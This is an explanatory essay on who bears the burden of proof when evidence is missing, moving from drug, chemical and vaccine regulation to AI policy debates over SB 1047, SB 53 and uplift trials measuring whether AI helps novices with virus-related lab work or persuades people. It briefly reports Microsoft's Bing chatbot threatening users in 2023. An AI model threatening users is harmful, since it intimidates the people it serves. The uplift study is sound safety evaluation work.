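Munro accepts that governments may have to act before they have good evidence, but wants them to begin trials as soon as they act. Governments could also have randomized the order in which places lifted a rule. This would have worked for masks or testing, but hardly for the first national lockdown. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported that locking down a week earlier might have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That figure comes from a model of how the virus spread, and its accuracy depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. Naked Capitalism's *Are Evidence-Based Medicine and Public Health Incompatible?* (2024) describes how the inquiry exposed a bitter disagreement between Heneghan and two of the scientists who built such models.

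## Who has to prove what while evidence is missing?

Governments had to decide about masks and schools in 2020 before anyone could have finished a trial. An evidence standard is little help then without a burden of proof, the rule about which side must produce evidence and what happens until it does. Suppose the only study of a new weedkiller is too small to show whether it causes cancer. The weedkiller stays off the market if the maker must first prove it safe, but it can be sold if the government must first prove it harmful. Officials can demand equally good evidence under both rules, but the first protects the public from a dangerous product, while the second protects the maker from a needless ban.

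### Thalidomide and asbestos

In the 1950s an American drug company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after a set period unless the agency objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which held up approval until doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of cases worldwide at more than 10,000. About 20,000 Americans still took thalidomide, because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs to test.

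In October 1962, Congress changed the law so that a drug stays off the market until the FDA actively approves it, and its maker must show with "adequate and well-controlled" studies that it works. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. The FDA explains the requirement by saying that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective. After the change, outside experts reviewed the drugs approved since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

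The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator instead. To restrict a chemical already in use, the US Environmental Protection Agency needed "substantial evidence", the same phrase the drug law uses for what a manufacturer must provide. The phrase has a different legal meaning in each law, but under both, the side that had to produce the evidence lost if the evidence fell short. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that a milder rule would be inadequate. It took the agency until 2024 to ban the last type of asbestos still being imported.

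The burden of proof also affects who pays for research. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it has run the trials, so it has a strong reason to run them quickly. A company whose product is already on sale has little to gain from a study that might find harm.

### How strong should the evidence be?

A simple rule for deciding whether to act on uncertain evidence is to act when:

probability of harm × size of the loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of acting

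Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a food dye kills 100 people a year, and the same chance that a disinfectant in drinking water does. Banning either would prevent any such deaths, so each ban would save an expected 0.1 × 100 = 10 lives a year. Replacing the dye would cost its users a little money, and few people would value that money above ten lives. But without the disinfectant, infections would kill 50 people a year. The government should therefore ban the dye and keep the disinfectant, although the evidence against them is equally strong. It should ban the disinfectant only if the probability of harm rises above 50 percent, because only then would the expected deaths from the disinfectant exceed the 50 deaths from infection.

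The first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea, went on sale in 1998. Doctors soon reported blocked bowels in some vaccinated babies, and the maker withdrew the vaccine in 1999. Researchers later estimated that the complication affected about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated babies. For every million American babies, rotavirus killed perhaps 5 to 15, while the vaccine would have caused about 100 blocked bowels, some of which needed surgery, so withdrawing it in the United States was reasonable. Worldwide, however, the virus killed about 3,300 children in every million. A vaccine that prevented only half of those deaths would have saved about 1,650 children, far more than the 100 it would have harmed. But poor countries were reluctant to use a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and its successors did not reach the American market until 2006.

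The rule is harder to use when nobody knows the probability, as with a harm that has never happened. It also compares acting now with never acting, although the best choice is sometimes to wait for a study. Waiting makes sense if the study will be quick and people can undo the harm, but it made less sense for CFCs.

### Inductive risk

Scientists may be unable to judge whether a claim is established without making a value judgment, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, people should want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting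 a hypothesis inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. This would work well for the dye and the disinfectant, since both decisions could use the same figure of 10 percent. It would also keep scientists from imposing their own values on everyone who uses their results.

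Heather Douglas replied in 2000 that values influence research before scientists have a probability to report. Her main example was a 1978 experiment in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic by-product of papermaking and other industries. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. The 1990 panel, which the paper industry had paid for, counted the fewest. A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls them all harmless.

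Defenders of Jeffrey's view can answer that the pathologist should report which slides are doubtful. That is good advice, but scientists make too many small choices to report every one, and an official who reads only the summary won't see those choices. Douglas thought values could help decide how much evidence is enough, but could never count as evidence themselves.

### How the tobacco industry used demands for proof

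A company that benefits from the default can try to preserve it by asking for more proof. In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumors in mice with tobacco tar, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and turned to a public relations firm. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, denying there was proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product".

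*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who urged Congress in 1965 to do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence". The US Surgeon General's advisers had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found similar tactics in disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. Some of the same people took part, including the physicist Frederick Seitz, who ran a research program for a tobacco company and later helped to lead an institute that cast doubt on global warming. Casper and colleagues see a parallel in some arguments against regulating AI.

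Similar wording is weak evidence of bad faith, though. The doctors who wanted a large trial of steroids for head injuries also thought the existing evidence was too weak, and they were right. A more informative test is whether the people demanding proof say what would satisfy them and help to obtain it. The tobacco companies fail this test. Some of their scientists privately accepted the link with cancer by the early 1960s, but the companies kept disputing it in public. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public for decades.

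### The "gold standard science" order

*Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in May, governs how federal agencies use research. It defines "gold standard" science by nine features, such as being reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. The order does not rank study designs, although doctors often use "gold standard" to mean a randomized trial. It requires officials to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance.

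The order's limit on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" affects the burden of proof more than its other parts do. Under the order, officials should rely on such assumptions only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are "otherwise pertinent" to the decision. In one of the order's examples, the National Marine Fisheries Service justified restrictions on lobster fishing with a worst-case projection of the North Atlantic right whale population that the agency thought was probably wrong, and a court overturned its decision.

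In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, called the order a "sea-change." A good argument for the limit on assumptions resembles Jeffrey's. If scientists build caution into a forecast, officials can't tell how likely the harm is, and may add more caution without realizing it. It would be better for scientists to publish an honest estimate and for officials to then decide openly how careful to be.

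But the order limits overly cautious assumptions without setting a matching limit on overly optimistic ones, although "highly unlikely" might cover some of those. The only past actions it requires agencies to review are those from the previous president's term, January 2021 to January 2025. FABBS, which represents societies of psychologists and brain scientists, objected in *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) that a political appointee would decide when scientific findings need correcting. Under the order, a senior appointee in each agency oversees complaints, can refer staff for discipline, and may consult scientific experts but does not have to.

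### Placebo trials for new vaccines

That same spring, the US health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it would require placebo-controlled trials of all new vaccines before approval. A department spokesman called this a "radical departure from past practices" (MPR News, *RFK Jr. to require placebo-controlled studies for new vaccines*, 2025). Kennedy said in a statement that vaccines should meet the "highest standards of safety and efficacy testing" (PBS, *RFK Jr. wants all new vaccines tested against a placebo*, 2025).

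The best argument for requiring placebo trials of new vaccines is that comparing a new vaccine with an old one cannot reveal a harm that both cause. If each gives 1 child in 1,000 a seizure, the two groups will look the same. However, researchers already use placebos when no vaccine exists. When one does, a placebo group would leave children exposed to a disease that doctors know how to prevent. Trials also take time, and ASCP's *HHS' Placebo Testing Requirement May Delay Approval Of Updated COVID-19 Vaccines* (2025) reports experts' fears that they would delay each year's updated Covid shots by months.

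A placebo trial can also miss a rare harm. Trials of the 1998 rotavirus vaccine included placebo groups, but with about 10,000 vaccinated babies they were too small to distinguish the extra cases of blocked bowels from chance. The danger first showed up in the government's system for reporting side effects. The department justified its demand partly by saying that this same system catches fewer than 1 percent of vaccine injuries, according to Scripps News' *HHS to mandate placebo testing on all new vaccines*.

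The department has not applied the demand to every new vaccine. Rudd (2026), in *FDA Panel Endorses New Flu Shot That Uses Tech Dissed by RFK*, describes the main trial of Moderna's new flu vaccine, which compared it with standard flu shots and found it 26.6 percent more effective in people aged 50 and over. The FDA at first refused to review the application because it said people over 65 in the comparison group should have received a stronger flu shot, not because the trial lacked a placebo group. It later approved the vaccine.

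Critics accuse the Trump administration of demanding less evidence of vaccines' harms than of their benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026) reports two examples. Kennedy replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines, and the new members largely dropped its rules for weighing evidence. At their first meeting, a speaker described a few reports of harm from a preservative and left out the large studies that had found it safe. Jay Bhattacharya, then acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, held back an observational study in which Covid vaccines cut hospitalizations by 55 percent, reportedly because he wanted a randomized trial. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was keeping politics out of science, and that critics who had stayed silent during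 the pandemic were "delusional or partisan hacks".

In August 2026 Trump signed a second order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). It recommends fewer vaccines for all children, on the grounds that other rich countries recommend fewer. It also recommends separate shots for measles, mumps and rubella once these are available, and a separate visit for each vaccine where possible. The order gives the health department 90 days to plan a study of the best timing, so it advised separate visits before that study had been done.

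Supporters of spacing out childhood vaccines could say that anyone who recommends an injection for a healthy child must prove it is needed, so fewer shots should be the default. Opponents can answer that the existing schedule already has evidence behind it, so those who want to change it have the burden of proof. The opponents have the better case on separate visits, because a child who waits for a second appointment is unprotected in the meantime. AP's *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines, against medical groups' guidance* (2026) reports that Trump defended the change by suggesting that the number or timing of shots might contribute to autism. Decades of studies have found no such link. In a Danish study of 657,461 children, autism was 0.93 times as common among those who had the combined measles vaccine as among those who had not (margin of error 0.85 to 1.02).

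By late 2026 the system for making vaccine recommendations had stalled. In March a federal judge had suspended Kennedy's cuts to the childhood schedule and barred his committee from meeting, a ruling the government was appealing in part. AP's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* reports that the CDC had made no recommendation on the new flu vaccine and that insurers were following the advice of doctors' groups instead. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the August order, says officials missed the order's 90-day deadline in November.

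### Precautions that backfire

People who worry about delay can underestimate the harm done by rules and advice based on weak evidence. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of babies at high risk of allergies not to give them peanuts before the age of three. The advice was plausible and seemed harmless. In a trial published in 2015, researchers in London randomly assigned 640 high-risk babies to eat peanut products regularly or to avoid them. By the age of five, 17.2 percent of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3.2 percent of those who ate them. The academy had withdrawn its advice in 2008, but by then many parents had followed it for years.

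Large regulations can backfire too. Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal and other fossil fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They concluded that this harm far outweighed the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste. Their figure depends on a model of which plants would otherwise have run, but it shows how much harm acting can do to people whom nobody can identify.

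A weak standard also makes a bad rule hard to remove, because the people who run a program or sell a required product will defend the rule. For example, prison visits meant to deter teenagers from crime continued after trials found them harmful.

### Patients who die waiting

Strict standards for drugs also harm people. If a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, delaying it a year for more testing results in 5,000 deaths. An official who approves a drug as harmful as thalidomide will face public anger, but hardly anyone will blame an official for deaths that an unapproved drug would have prevented. Officials therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the decision rule justifies.

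In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making the remaining ones noticeably better. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, so American caution may have spared some patients serious injury. Its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

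In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, drawing attention to the harm that waiting for evidence can do. In 1992, the agency created accelerated approval for serious diseases. Under this system, a company can sell a drug to patients who can't wait once it shows that the drug improves an early sign, such as the size of a tumor, but it must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

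Several HIV drugs reached patients sooner through accelerated approval, and later trials confirmed their benefits. The record for cancer drugs is weaker. For 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, trials had shown after more than five years that patients lived longer or better in only 20. Companies have less reason to finish a confirming trial quickly once a drug is on sale, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the trial be under way before it grants approval.

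## What do people mean by evidence-based AI policy?

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug works before they can sell it. AI developers face no comparable rule. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have put some of the burden of proof on them, but the governor vetoed it, partly because he wanted a law based on evidence. Supporters and opponents of regulation have since appealed to "evidence-based AI policy", but they disagree about what has to be shown and who has to show it.

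### The dispute over SB 1047

The bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, feared that such models could help someone create a new pathogen or shut down a power grid. The bill would have required developers to test for these dangers and take reasonable steps to reduce them, and it would have forbidden them to release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

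Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, asking the legislature to put the bill aside. In the letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also argued that the bill was premature because nobody had yet developed standard tests for whether a model was dangerous, so companies would be liable under guidance that did not exist.

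Other opponents also made these two points. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy". A coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to kill large numbers of people.

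Lofgren's source for her claim about mass casualties gave it little support. She cited a paper in which Sayash Kapoor and other researchers found that existing research was insufficient to show how much risk was added by models that anyone can download. This was an absence of evidence, as when a small drug trial finds no significant benefit. NetChoice was right that no such attack had happened, but the lack of attacks with existing models is weak evidence about more capable ones.

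Lofgren's objection to the remedy was stronger, and closer to evidence-based medicine. A medical trial usually tests a treatment on people who clearly have a disease, whereas much of the argument over SB 1047 was about whether there was a problem to remedy. Lofgren was also asking whether the remedy would work. But she did not hold her preferred remedy to the same standard. In a later letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) recommended federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. They reasoned sensibly that a person could download a model released in another state, but cited no study showing that such controls would work better.

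Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the developers themselves had identified these risks and that the largest developers had already promised to run the tests. He added that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass anything. Four well-known professors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, supported him in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it did not require a government agency's permission to train a model.

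In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that a law for California alone might be justified. But he wanted it based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI systems were developing. He also thought that the cost of training a model was a poor guide to its danger, because a small, specialized model might be more dangerous than a large one, and a large one might be doing something harmless. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that the governor had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

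Not everyone accepted that the risks Lofgren called demonstrable had been demonstrated. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University center, who dismissed rules against AI discrimination because, he said, there had been no "massive evidence" of it. Lofgren and Helberg each demanded more evidence about the harms they considered less urgent.

### How much risk does AI add?

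Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wanted governments to keep to existing law until researchers understood the "marginal risk" of AI. The term usually means the risk that AI adds beyond that of older technology, such as search engines. For example, a chatbot adds little risk if it gives a criminal instructions that he could already find in a library.

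Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, defines it more narrowly, as a new *class* of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. The difference matters for AI that makes an old crime easier. If voice-cloning software let one swindler phone a thousand families a day instead of ten, the added harm could be enormous, but it might not count under Casado's definition because phone fraud is not a new class of risk.

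Casado also pointed to warnings that had not come true. Some people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2, an early text generator, was too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since done little to change the threats people face. This is a fair criticism of those forecasts. But he then suggested that the best policy might be to invest aggressively in AI, without asking for the same proof that this would be safe.

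He also stood to gain from lighter regulation because he invested in AI companies. He acknowledged this, saying that he "clearly" had a bias and should be a voice in the debate without driving it (Fortune, 2024).

Casado appealed to a group of respected academics, probably the seventeen researchers who published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that September (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They did call for research on marginal risk, and they said that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. But they also wanted governments to help produce that evidence, which is a more active role than Casado had in mind.

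In a longer version in July 2025, they and three new co-authors explained how. They said governments should encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose their safety practices, collect reports of harm, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also suggested agreeing in advance on what to do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether or when AI will be able to help build a weapon could still accept a rule that applies only if it can.

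### Can anyone put a probability on catastrophe?

The decision rule in the previous section multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is reliable enough to use. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is on their website, AI as Normal Technology.

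They consider how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction by AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents by similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid that has never struck, because they have counted many small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory connects today's AI to a catastrophe. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, while the median among people with excellent records on other questions was 0.38 percent.

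A good record on other questions also can't settle which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. She might overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two forecast different events, a common scoring method would need about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she was worse. If they forecast the same events, tens of thousands might be enough, which is still far more than most people ever make.

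This is a strong argument against basing a costly law on a figure such as 3 percent, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. In a comment on the website, then called AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would be useful whether the risk turned out to be large or negligible.

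### Rules that make developers produce evidence

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but think the evidence available to governments is biased toward inaction. Companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they know more about whether a model will produce an openly racist sentence than about subtler biases in its output. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before breaking apart on its tenth launch.

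Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the less a government knows about AI, the more it needs developers to keep records and share them.

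They list 15 goals for such rules. The rules could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessment, and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and the United States had fully met one.

People who disagree about the danger of AI might still agree on reporting rules, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A licensing system that costs $10 billion and halves the expected loss is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 2 percent. A reporting rule that costs $20 million and cuts the expected loss by 1 percent is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.2 percent. Two people who put the probability at 0.5 percent and 5 percent will disagree about licensing but can both support reporting. Someone who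 puts it at one in a million will reject both.

Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough, because a company's records of risks can be used against it in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses not to write down dangers, since an engineer's worried email could later sway a jury against them. Requiring every developer to document its risks would prevent companies from avoiding legal trouble by not looking for risks.

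Critics might reply that process rules are a first step toward heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that heavier rules were needed. That is a good answer for most of their list, but they also want courts to be able to compare a company's documents with its competitors'. A developer whose safety practices fell behind its rivals' could then lose a lawsuit, so the paperwork rules would also pressure companies to change their conduct, as Casper and colleagues intend. The burden could therefore be heavier than the paperwork alone.

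Casper and colleagues also accused some of the seventeen researchers of hiding conflicts of interest. The September 2024 statement listed only university affiliations, but they said five of the researchers also had positions in industry, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. That October somebody added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. The July 2025 version named many of the authors' company ties, including Fei-Fei Li's at World Labs and Ion Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale. It cited the paper that had made the accusation but did not address the charge.

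The original omission was a fault, since a legislator would want to know that some of the people asking for more evidence might be affected by the law. But it does not show that they were stalling as the tobacco companies did. They asked for disclosure rules that would apply to their own companies, and named kinds of research that would help settle the question. Casper and colleagues found the proposed research too vague, and asked how anyone would know when it was finished.

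### How the California report departs from medicine

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li and other experts on an analysis of the most advanced models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025. Several of its contributors had signed the 2024 statement.

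The report notes that evidence-based policy in medicine has often given priority to randomized trials. It considers the science of AI, including the methods for testing models, too immature for that, so it counts other systematic analysis as evidence: computer modeling, tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, scientific theory, and comparisons with the history of other technologies.

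One reason for AI policy to look beyond trials is that nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe or wait for one to happen to measure the harm. The immaturity of AI science is a weaker reason. As Deaton and Cartwright pointed out, a trial lets researchers estimate an effect without understanding its causes, so trials should be especially useful in a young science.

The California report argues that prediction can be enough, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and chemists studying the ozone layer could check most of the steps in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI has no such theory. Predictions about it may still be right, but they deserve less confidence than predictions about a bomb.

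The historical comparisons have a different weakness, which is that all six suggest governments should act early or demand disclosure. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and in 1988 a student's program spread out of control and disabled or slowed an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the connected computers. Tobacco and oil companies concealed what their own scientists knew. Regulation worked in the other three cases, which are pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. A reviewer who followed Cochrane's procedure would have set rules in advance for choosing cases, and might have had to include some in which a precaution did harm, such as the advice to keep peanuts from babies.

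The report says that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it does not claim that history settles the question. It says that officials should concentrate on marginal risk and treat the gaps in the evidence as a reason to collect more. It also says that the evidence has grown since the veto, citing developers' own warnings that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons.

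They took their description of the problem from the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by Bengio with advisers from 30 countries. Its 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared. In the 2026 edition, the danger of acting too early is that governments will *entrench* measures that do not work, while the danger of waiting for conclusive data is still that society will be left exposed to serious harm. The new wording accounts for how hard it often is to repeal bad rules. It also strengthens the case for starting with rules that produce information officials can use to correct later ones.

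### What legislatures enacted

On September 29, 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. A California State Senate press release supported the bill by quoting the California report on the growing evidence of danger. Wiener had dropped the ban on releasing risky models but kept the disclosure provisions, which some of his opponents had already accepted. In August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo had opposed SB 1047 as a whole but welcomed its public reporting and whistleblower protections.

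New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the final version has no such ban. Illinois legislators also considered a bill in 2025 requiring published safety plans and yearly outside audits, and the state has since enacted a law, SB 315.

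| Law | Information developers must provide | Limits on their conduct |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plans, outside audits and incident reports | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers must be able to shut down models they control |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety plans, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | Large developers must follow their own published plans |
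| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Much the same, but serious incidents within 72 hours | Much the same |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Technical documents, test results and serious incidents | Developers must reduce serious risks. Regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |

The European law limits conduct the most. Its duties for these models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

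The two American laws in the table serve mainly to gather information. They require companies to follow safety plans that the companies write themselves, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The public can at least read the plan and compare it with competitors' plans, which is how Casper and colleagues hoped disclosure would raise standards.

Casado and his firm, a16z, have moved from asking for evidence first to arguing about where the law should apply. The notes to the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* argue for regulating harmful uses of AI instead of its development, because rules on development are hard to define and may discourage companies from releasing open models. Existing laws against fraud and discrimination would apply, and a16z wants any new law to define the marginal risk it addresses. This approach would suit common harms such as fraud,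 where officials can count cases and prosecute offenders. It would work less well for irreversible harms, because prosecutors can act only after someone has attempted one. Officials would also have to define the marginal risk of such harms without the records that rules on development could provide.

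## What can stand in for a trial when an AI risk cannot be trialed?

Officials who want to know the marginal risk of AI can learn part of it from ordinary randomized trials. Researchers can divide the danger into smaller questions, and the evidence they can get depends on the question:

| Question | Evidence researchers can get |
|---|---|
| Does AI help people do something harmful? | Randomized trials with a harmless version of the task |
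| Will a model break rules in a given situation? | Repeated simulations |
| Has a model already broken rules in the real world? | Investigations of incidents |
| Could AI cause a catastrophe that has never happened? | Records of safe operation, analysis of possible faults, study of the model's internal workings, theory |

### Trials of what AI helps people do

An uplift trial randomly assigns people access to an AI system to measure how much it improves their performance on a task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work like that needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safety filters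 switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks without human help, using harmless materials. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This surprised many experts because AI models had done well on written tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading virologists averaged 22 percent on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another study, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Relying on such scores is like judging the drugs in CAST by the extra heartbeats, which they reduced without preventing deaths. In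 the laboratory, the models often gave wrong answers that looked plausible, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial does not rule out a real benefit. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the margin of error runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to succeed. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

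A rating by the steps of GRADE depends on the question. The ratings below are an illustration, not the verdict of a GRADE panel:

| | Did the models of mid-2025 help novices with these tasks? | Would today's models help a novice make a dangerous virus? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No deduction: random assignment, blinded assessors, similar dropout in both groups | No deduction |
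| Inconsistency | No deduction: only one trial | No deduction |
| Imprecision | Two levels: only nine people succeeded | Two levels |
| Indirectness | No deduction | At least one level: older models, harmless tasks, and no need to obtain materials or set up a laboratory |
| Publication bias | No deduction: registered in advance | No deduction |
| Rating | Low | Very low |

The deduction for imprecision depends on how large an effect would matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a fivefold increase in a future trial would mean a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The margin of error excludes a fivefold increase for the 2025 models, so a panel that cared only about effects that large might deduct less for imprecision, though it would still have to deduct for outdated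 models.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, that developers released four leading models while the trial was running. He suggests running large trials about every six months to check the faster tests that developers use in between. At $1.9 million, the trial cost about as much as some written tests. His plan assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial later finds a danger, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts invent new weapons would also be harder, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no standard measure of success.

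Trials are more informative when the outcome is common and quick to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to discuss a British policy question by text with an AI model or a human persuader, or to chat with an AI about something else. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (margin of error 3.1 to 6.1). In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

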